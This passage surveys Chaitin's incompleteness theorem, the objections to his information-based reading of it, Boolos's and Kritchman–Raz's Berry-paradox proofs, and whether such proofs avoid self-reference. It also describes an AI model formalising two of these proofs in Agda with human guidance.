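Chaitin thought the theorem explained why theories are incomplete. In *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, Chaitin (1982) argued that a theorem cannot be derived from axioms that contain less information than it does. He compared this to having "ten pounds of axioms and a twenty-pound theorem". On this view, L reflects how much information a theory contains, and incompleteness is natural and widespread.

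Taken literally, the principle is false if information means Kolmogorov complexity. Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, give the example of "*n* + 1 = 1 + *n*". Peano arithmetic proves this for every number *n*, including numbers whose shortest description is far longer than the axioms. Every theory with infinitely many theorems has some that are more complex than the theory itself, because only finitely many sentences have a complexity below any given number.

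Chaitin conceded this in 1992 and restated the principle: axioms of complexity N cannot prove that a specific object has complexity substantially greater than N. Salehi remarks that this is just the incompleteness theorem again. Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998) traces the original mistake to confusing the complexity of a sentence with the complexity that the sentence attributes to something else. For example, "K(*x*) > 1,000,000" is a short sentence if *x* is a million zeros. It is unprovable because it is false, not because the sentence itself is complex.

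Calude and Jürgensen tried to save the principle with a different measure, the complexity of a sentence minus its length. This gives "*n* + 1 = 1 + *n*" a low value however large *n* is, and they argued that no theorem of a sound theory has a value above some limit. Salehi answers with sentences of the form "if 0 = 1, then S". Every theory proves these, since anything follows from a contradiction, and adding the same few symbols to S hardly changes its value. So if some S has a value well above the limit, some theorem is above it too, and if no sentence does, the limit rules out almost no sentences.

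No other whole-number measure can do much better. Suppose a theorem never weighs more than the theory that proves it. A contradiction then has the greatest weight, because it proves everything, and a logical truth has the least. Only finitely many whole numbers lie between the two, but there are infinitely many theories of arithmetic of different strength, so infinitely many of them must have the same weight. Salehi finds measures that satisfy the principle, such as one that gives a theory weight 0 if its axioms are all true in some fixed mathematical structure and 1 otherwise. But such a measure is unrelated to the length of programs.

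L, here meaning the smallest number that works as a bound, has a similar problem. The first published criticism was probably van Lambalgen's *Algorithmic information theory* (1989). There is an infinite series of ever stronger theories between Peano arithmetic and ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), and van Lambalgen argued that infinitely many of them have the same L. L cannot fall as the theories get stronger, and it cannot exceed the L of ZF, so it can rise only finitely often. Van Lambalgen added that nobody knew whether ZF has a higher L than Peano arithmetic.

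Raatikainen replied that this last question has no definite answer, because L depends on how one encodes programs. For any theory, there is a programming language in which L is zero. This language gives the shortest code to a program that searches for a proof that some *x* has complexity above zero, and outputs that *x*. If the program found such a proof, *x* would have complexity zero, so a sound theory contains no such proof. The language is otherwise normal, and programs can translate between it and any standard one. In the language built this way for ZFC, L is zero for ZFC and for every weaker theory, down to the most elementary arithmetic.

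Ω depends on the encoding in the same way. Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC, if its arithmetical theorems are true, cannot determine a single digit of Ω. *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness* (Calude, 2002) extended the construction. So although determining N digits of Ω may require N bits of axioms, N bits are not always enough to determine even one digit.

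A defender of Chaitin can fairly object that these languages are contrived, and that in one fixed, natural language L has a definite value for each theory. A real result does hold in Chaitin's LISP, where a theory that proves some specific object to have complexity above a million bits must itself have a complexity of nearly a million bits. But this only sets an upper limit on L, which can be far below the theory's complexity even in a natural language. In van Lambalgen's series, infinitely many theories share one value of L, while their own complexities have no upper bound, since only finitely many theories have a listing program below a given length.

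A more promising defence rests on what statements about complexity can prove as axioms. Bienvenu and colleagues show that Peano arithmetic, with all true statements "K(*x*) > *n*" added as axioms, proves every true statement that a particular program never halts. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can be put in this form, because a program can search for a counterexample. They also show that higher bounds make stronger axioms. For each *n*, there is an *n*-bit string whose complexity, added as a single axiom, proves all true lower bounds up to *n* minus a constant. All the true statements "K(*x*) > *n*" for that *n* together prove no lower bound above *n* plus a constant.

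In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) uses these results to partly vindicate Chaitin, but acknowledges, in a passage Salehi quotes, that the principle they support is much weaker than the original. The difficulty is that the strength of such an axiom depends on *x* as well as on *n*. Adding true complexity statements about most strings of every length can still leave a theory weak.

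## Do proofs built on Berry's paradox avoid self-reference?

Incompleteness proofs built on Berry's paradox avoid one kind of self-reference but keep another. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", refers specifically to itself, while Berry's phrase refers to all names of integers, including itself. The proofs therefore need no sentence that refers specifically to itself. They still encode proofs or programs as numbers, and proving the second incompleteness theorem this way also requires a theory that can prove statements about its own proofs.

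### The liar and Berry's phrase

Gödel's 1931 proof starts from the liar paradox but replaces "not true" with "unprovable". For a given formal theory, Gödel constructed a sentence G of arithmetic that amounts to "G has no proof in this theory". If the theory proved G, G would be false. A sound theory therefore does not prove G, which makes G true.

Chaitin explains how a sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself. Every sentence has a code number, but no sentence can contain the numeral for its own code, because the numeral would be too long. Gödel's sentence G instead describes a calculation whose result is the code of G, and states that the sentence with that code has no proof. Logicians construct such a sentence by diagonalization, which replaces the variable in a formula with the formula's own code.

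Berry's phrase needs no such construction. It contains no description of itself. The word "nameable" covers all short expressions, and the phrase is included only because it is one of them.

In early 1974 Chaitin telephoned Gödel to describe a new incompleteness proof based on Berry's paradox. Gödel answered, "It doesn't matter which paradox you use." He had already written in a footnote to his 1931 paper that other paradoxes of this sort would give similar proofs. Serény's *Boolos-style proofs of limitative theorems* provides good evidence for this claim. The liar paradox is the model for the standard proofs of Gödel's first theorem, Tarski's theorem about truth, and Alonzo Church's theorem that no program can decide which statements a consistent theory of arithmetic proves. Serény derives all three theorems from Berry's paradox instead, by applying one argument to different theories.

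Priest argued in 1994 that the liar paradox has the same structure as Berry's paradox. Berry's paradox maps a set of integers with short names to the least integer outside it. The liar maps a describable set of truths to the sentence "This sentence is not in that set". If the sentence were in the set, it would be true, and so it would not be in the set. It is therefore outside the set, which makes it true. But if the set contains all truths, the sentence must also be in it, which is a contradiction.

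*Beyond the Limits of Thought*, Priest's later book, excludes some self-referential paradoxes from this pattern, and *Two objections to Priest's Inclosure Schema* (2013), a post on the logic blog M-Phi, objects to the exclusion. The hardest case is Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 0 = 1". Suppose the sentence is true. Then 0 = 1 follows. So if the sentence is true, 0 = 1, which is what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore true, and 0 = 1. It refers to itself as directly as the liar does, but it contains no "not", and nothing ends up both inside and outside a collection. A pattern meant to explain self-reference in general should cover it.

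Even if Priest is right about the liar and Berry's paradox, the two use very different operations. The liar's operation has to produce a sentence that refers to itself, while Berry's only has to find the least integer outside a set. Finding that integer is ordinary arithmetic, so a proof can use Berry's operation without diagonalization.

### Boolos's proof

Chaitin's proof uses programs as names, while one by the philosopher George Boolos uses formulas. *Una demostración del Teorema de Incompletitud de Gödel* (Boolos, 1989) is the Spanish translation of his short paper in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. It proves that no program lists all the true statements of arithmetic and no false ones.

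Given any program that lists only true statements, a formula names *n* if the program lists the statement that *n* and no other number satisfies the formula. For example, "*x* + *x* = 4" names 2 if the program lists "for every *x*, *x* + *x* = 4 if and only if *x* = 2". In Boolos's language, which has sixteen symbols, the numeral for *n* is 0 preceded by *n* copies of *s*, the sign for adding one, so the numeral for 4 is *ssss*0.

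1. There are at most 16ⁱ formulas with *i* symbols. No formula names two numbers, because the list contains only truths. So formulas with fewer than *y* symbols name only finitely many numbers, and there is a least number that none of them names.
2. Let A(*x*, *y*) be a formula for "*x* is the least number not named by a formula with fewer than *y* symbols", and let *k* be the number of symbols in A.
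3. Let F(*x*) be the formula "there is a *y* such that *y* = 10 × *k* and A(*x*, *y*)". The numeral for 10 has 11 symbols, the numeral for *k* has *k* + 1, A has *k*, and the remaining signs number 12. The total is 2*k* + 24.
4. This is less than 10*k* whenever *k* is greater than 3, and A is much longer than three symbols.
5. Let *n* be the least number not named by a formula with fewer than 10*k* symbols. Then *n* is the only number that satisfies F. If the program listed this fact, F would name *n*, although F has fewer than 10*k* symbols. So the statement "*n* is the only number that satisfies F" is true, but the program never lists it.

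If A had 1,000 symbols, F would have 2,024, well below the limit of 10,000. The multiplication sign is essential because the numeral for 10,000 has 10,001 symbols, so a formula that wrote out the limit directly would exceed it.

The contradiction in Berry's paradox does not return, because F is true only of *n* but does not name *n*. The formula A exists because arithmetic can describe what a program outputs. If naming were defined in terms of truth, arithmetic could not express it, by Tarski's theorem.

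Boolos assumes that the program lists no falsehoods, which for a formal theory means assuming soundness. Serény shows that a consistent theory with a little arithmetic also leaves a true statement of this kind unproved. A consistent but unsound theory might still refute that statement, so this result alone doesn't show that the theory is incomplete. Serény therefore uses Church's theorem to prove the first incompleteness theorem for all consistent theories with that much arithmetic.

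Both Gödel's proof and Boolos's need code numbers, because A is a formula of arithmetic about formulas. In the usual proof, the number substituted into the crucial formula is the formula's own code, while in Boolos's it is *n*, the number that the formula is true of. Boolos therefore concludes that the new proof does not use diagonalization.

Some readers praised the proof for being short. Boolos replied in a letter that, once the encoding is in place, a proof by diagonalization is even shorter. Berry's paradox interested him because it gives "a different sort of reason" for incompleteness.

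### Why the second theorem needs more work

Gödel's sentence G leads almost immediately to the second incompleteness theorem. A theory with enough arithmetic can prove "if this theory is consistent, then G has no proof", and "G has no proof" is equivalent to G. So if the theory proved its own consistency, it would also prove G, which it can't do if it is consistent.

Chaitin's proof has no such last step. The theory can prove that if it is consistent, it does not prove "K(*x*) > L" for any *x*. This conclusion does not have the form "K(*x*) > L", so a proof of consistency would not immediately produce one of the proofs that Chaitin's theorem forbids. The theory can also prove that some *x* has complexity above L, but not which one. Boolos's proof has a similar gap. It shows that a true statement about *n* is missing, but the survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020)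 points out that no algorithm computes that statement.

Petr Vopěnka in 1966 and Makoto Kikuchi in 1997 proved Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from Berry's paradox using model theory, the study of the structures that satisfy a theory's axioms.

### Kritchman and Raz's proof

Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, found a more elementary way. Let T be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, and let L be its complexity bound. Consider the integers from 0 to 2ᴸ⁺¹, and let *m* be the number of them with K(*x*) > L. There are more integers in this range than programs of at most L bits, so T can prove by counting that *m* is at least 1. (An exact count gives at least 2, but the proof needs only 1.)

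Now suppose that T proves its own consistency.

1. If *m* were 1, every integer in the range except one would have a program of at most L bits. T could prove this for each of them by reproducing the program's run. Since T has already proved that *m* is at least 1, it could conclude that the remaining integer has complexity above L. By Chaitin's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove this about any particular integer.
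2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if T is consistent, then *m* is at least 2". By assumption it also proves that T is consistent. So it proves that *m* is at least 2.
3. If *m* were 2, T could prove that all the integers but two have short programs. Since T has proved that *m* is at least 2, it could conclude that both of the others have complexity above L, which is again impossible. So T proves that *m* is at least 3.
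4. T can continue in this way until it proves that *m* is greater than the number of integers in the range. But T also proves that *m* cannot be greater than that, so T is inconsistent, contrary to what we assumed.

If L were 2, which is far too small for a real theory, the range would contain the nine integers from 0 to 8. After nine rounds, T would prove that *m* is at least 10. With L = 10,014, as in the example for Chaitin's theorem, the number of rounds would have 3,015 digits. The proof would be too long for anyone to write out, but it would be finite, which is enough for a contradiction.

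The argument applies only if T proves its own consistency, so it does not show that every theory is inconsistent. If T is consistent, step 1 shows that *m* is at least 2. But step 3 uses a proof of this in T, and T may have no such proof if it cannot prove its own consistency. In fact, a consistent T can never prove that *m* is at least its true value, because T could then verify all the short programs and conclude that each of the remaining integers has complexity above L.

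The argument resembles the surprise examination paradox. A teacher announces that there will be an exam next week and that the students will not know the day until it comes. The students reason that the exam cannot be on Friday, because they would know on Thursday night. The same reasoning then excludes Thursday and every earlier day. Kritchman and Raz take "knowing" that the exam is on a certain day to mean being able to prove it from the announcement, without also being able to prove that it is on another day. The second condition matters because inconsistent assumptions prove everything. To exclude Friday, the students therefore have to assume that the announcement is consistent with their other assumptions, which they cannot prove, by the second incompleteness theorem. Students who believe that these assumptions are consistent can exclude Friday but no earlier day. This diagnosis is plausible,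 but it depends on treating knowledge as a kind of proof. Kritchman and Raz need diagonalization to write the announcement formally, because it refers to itself, but their proof of the incompleteness theorem does not use diagonalization.

### A machine-checked version

Thierry Coquand, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, reports in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) that the AI model Claude wrote proofs of Chaitin's theorem and of Kritchman and Raz's argument. The proofs are written in Agda, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Coquand wrote none of the code. They are about Basic Recursive Arithmetic, a weak theory whose formulas have no symbols for "for all" or "there exists".

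Chaitin's proof requires the theory to describe running programs. Basic Recursive Arithmetic cannot define a single function that evaluates all its own functions, because that function would grow too fast. Without any suggestion from Coquand, Claude instead described a machine that runs a program one small step at a time. It then had to show that, for each function, the theory can express a number of steps within which the machine is certain to finish. Claude got stuck here. Coquand suggested a method due to Robin Gandy and William Howard, which builds the bound for each function from the bounds for the simpler functions it is made from. With only this hint, Claude completed the proof. Coquand still thinks current models need "constant" supervision in such work.

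In the Agda proof, let N be the number of programs of length at most L. There are N + 1 integers from 0 to N, so they cannot all have programs that short, and the theory can prove this. The proof then removes the integers from the range one at a time, starting with 0, instead of counting those of high complexity.

Suppose the theory has proved that the integers from *r* to N do not all have short programs. If those from *r* + 1 to N all did, the theory could prove this by running the programs, and so prove that *r* has no short program. By Chaitin's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1, which the assumed proof of consistency rules out. So the integers from *r* + 1 to N do not all have short programs either. After N + 1 such steps, the range is empty and the theory has proved that some integer in it lacks a short program, which is a contradiction.

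Kritchman and Raz's steps must cover every possible selection of integers with short programs, whereas this version removes the integers in a fixed order. It therefore gives an explicit procedure for converting any proof of the theory's consistency into a proof of 0 = 1.

Coquand thinks this argument is closer to the paradox of the heap than to the surprise examination. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, there should still be a heap when all the grains are gone. In the Agda proof, too, each step looks harmless and the contradiction appears only at the end. But "heap" is vague, while N is a definite number that a program can compute. Every step is valid if the theory proves its own consistency, so that assumption is the only thing left to reject.

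### How much self-reference remains

The mathematician Edward Nelson doubted that Peano arithmetic is consistent and hoped to use Kritchman and Raz's argument to prove it inconsistent. In *Elements*, Nelson (2015) calls their argument a "stunning proof without self-reference". He announced a proof of inconsistency in September 2011, but withdrew it after Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error. *Elements* is an unfinished attempt to repair that proof.

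Nelson's description of Kritchman and Raz's proof is right if self-reference means a sentence that describes itself. Their proof contains no such sentence, and the search program in Chaitin's theorem does not contain its own text. But that program searches for a proof that some *x* has no program of N bits or fewer, and it is itself one of the programs of N bits or fewer, just as Berry's phrase is one of the short expressions it refers to. The proof works because of this kind of self-reference, so no proof of Berry's type can avoid it.

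Kritchman and Raz's proof also relies on T to prove facts about its own proofs. For example, whenever T proves a statement, it must also prove that the statement has a proof in T. Step 3 needs this because its argument, carried out in T, uses the fact that T has already proved that *m* is at least 2. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) calls such conditions "a kind of self-reference". The standard proof from Gödel's sentence relies on the same conditions.

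Berry's paradox and diagonalization are also not sharply separate methods. According to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, Kikuchi used Berry's paradox to construct an undecidable statement without diagonalization, and Kikuchi, Kurahashi and Sakai later showed that diagonalization produces the same statement.

Visser (2018), in *From Tarski to Gödel*, sets a much stricter standard, which excludes diagonalization, circularity and anything that resembles them. By that standard, Visser knew of no convincing proof of the second incompleteness theorem without self-reference, although Kritchman and Raz had published theirs eight years earlier. Visser derived the theorem from Tarski's theorem about truth without any further self-reference, but a proof of Tarski's theorem that meets the same standard is still missing.
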